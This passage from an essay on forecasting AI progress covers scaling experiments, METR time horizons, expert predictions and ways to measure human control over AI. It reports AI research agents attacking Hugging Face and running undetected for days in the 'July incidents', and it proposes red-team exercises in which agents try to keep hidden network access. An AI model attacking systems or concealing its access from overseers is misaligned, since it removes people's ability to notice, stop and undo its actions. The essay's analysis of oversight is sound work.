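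Few organisations can afford the largest of these runs, but those that can may already have the models they need. OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's error, and companies still need such small runs to plan large ones. They would only have to test the small models on strategy and publish the results. The nearest public example of such an experiment is the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, which nobody had trained it to do, but the experiment didn't test strategy against opponents.

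The reverse experiment keeps compute fixed and changes the method. Researchers have done this with small models, where newer training text saved more compute than newer designs did. Davidson has asked AI companies to do it with their best methods. He illustrates how a method's benefit could grow with scale using mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In his invented figures, it improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If newer methods still brought large gains at equal compute, Davidson's feedback loop and the indirect route would both look stronger. If the gains mostly disappeared, automated researchers would need ever larger training runs to keep making progress.

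OpenAI accidentally ran a version of this experiment with the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. That model was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol because it was trained differently, not because it was larger.

### Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over

Two days before METR's results, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), with data on how its own researchers use agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

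Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts are far too high. One forecast, which converts Epoch AI's general index into METR time horizons, gives the best models at the start of September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

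Some of this gap comes from requiring 80% success. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two OpenAI results, 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at around three hours, gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. METR's own tests found a 50% horizon of about 27 hours, around 13 times as long. The forecast Naam criticises also seems to have exceeded METR's result, even though 50% success is a much easier standard than 80%.

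Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, and METR removes such tasks from its tests. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and people might miss 80% too. A fair comparison would need the success rate of OpenAI's human researchers on the same tasks.

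A 13-fold gap is large, but it could be either a delay or a lasting limit. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would close it in about 13 months. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models see poorly. At the same rate, closing that gap would take 19 to 24 months.

The growth rate on messy work is therefore more informative than the size of the gap. If scaling is enough, horizons for messy work should start lower but grow about as fast. If models lack something that messy work requires, growth there should level off while scores on checkable tasks keep rising. METR found similar exponential trends across several fields, which favours the first prediction. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied,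 which favours the second. But four months is a short period, and researchers probably give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Another year of the same data, with a fixed set of tasks, could change the probability of each view more than any mathematical result.

### Learning on the job, money and rivals

METR's tasks give little information about continual learning, because everyone starts each task without background knowledge. A better test would give an agent and a person the same 50 related jobs in the same company over several months. The person should get faster and make fewer mistakes as they learn how the company works. Researchers could also give the agent's notes to a fresh copy of the same model. If the agent improved as much as the person, and the fresh copy did equally well with the notes, note-taking would be a good enough substitute for changing the weights. If the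 agent was still making its first-week mistakes in the third month, Sutton's objection would look much stronger.

Tests that involve money or opponents are rarer, and the best-known ones are old. In 2022, Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league for *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program, so its ranking is evidence that machines can handle this kind of strategy, but not that scaling up a language model is enough. In Project Vend, a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into giving discounts.

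Higher-priced tasks aren't necessarily harder for AI. In SWE-Lancer, a test OpenAI made from freelance programming jobs with real prices, a job's price had no relation to how often models succeeded, according to METR's January note. The note also puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

A modern version of the shop experiment could give an agent a year to build a business against human-run competitors, with some starting money and a budget for hiring people to do physical work. Repeating it with models trained on ten and a hundred times as much compute would show whether scale improved results. Byrnes doubts that language models can build large companies without people stepping in to keep them on track, so a clear success would be strong evidence against his view. The experiment would have to start small, to limit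 the harm and because an agent with a large budget could succeed by luck or by paying for other people's judgement.

### What would change people's minds

In his essay on teams of agents, Naam writes that it is hard to see even billions of today's models making repeated breakthroughs without better ways of dividing problems among them. He would have to reconsider his view if large teams began to solve much harder problems than a single agent can with plenty of time, or if horizons for real work inside companies began to catch up with the forecasts. He also wants Anthropic, which redacted much of METR's assessment, to publish the same kind of data that OpenAI does.

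Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have made predictions with dates. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

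Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027. He expects models' other weaknesses, such as needing so much data, to disappear fairly quickly afterwards. This is close to a pure statement of the indirect route. Full automation in 2027 would be stronger evidence for his forecast than its absence would be against it. Suppose he gives it a 52% chance and Erdil would give it 5%. Someone who trusts them equally should become 91% confident in Kokotajlo's forecast if it happens, but only 66% confident in Erdil's if it doesn't.

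People who hold different views would need to agree in advance on what full automation of research means. A workable standard would be that a company's research keeps up its pace for a month while its human researchers only watch.

Erdil also predicts that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions could help test both his view and Kokotajlo's against that of LeCun, who thinks language models are helpless in the physical world. They won't show whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right, because Kokotajlo expects far more by then. The games would also test how quickly AI learns something unfamiliar, provided developers hadn't already trained it on them.

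In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and in July they raised this to roughly 75%. Naam finds that the same scenario overstates horizons inside OpenAI 111-fold, but slightly slower progress wouldn't produce so large a gap. If a forecast had horizons doubling every four months for 18 months and reality ran at 75% of that pace, the forecast would be too high by a factor of only about two. Most of Naam's gap must come from comparing benchmark tasks with real work, which is the same disagreement about whether gains carry over.

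### Evidence about control

Nearly all these measurements are of what AI can do, and capability alone doesn't determine control. A model with a 2,700-hour time horizon could still be a tool that its owner can switch off, while a much weaker system could be impossible to remove from a power grid that depends on it. Evidence about control would also have to include how well people could notice, refuse and undo what AI does.

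The July incidents supplied a few such figures. AISI's security team stopped every run within an hour of noticing a problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. OpenAI took nine days to trace an attack to its own agents. If those times get shorter as agents become more capable, people are keeping up. Companies could also measure this with exercises in which agents try to keep hidden access to a sealed network while security staff try to find and remove them. The staff wouldn't know in advance when an exercise would start. Because the defenders would have AI too, repeating the exercise with successive models would show whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more.

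To test for gradual loss of control, a company or ministry could switch off its AI systems for a day without warning and record which work stops, how long people take to resume it, and which decisions nobody remembers how to make. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, each year's shutdown should be harder to work through than the last. OpenAI already counts the code its researchers change and the experiments they run. Doing the same on a day when its agents are switched off would give a first estimate of how much the company could still do without them.
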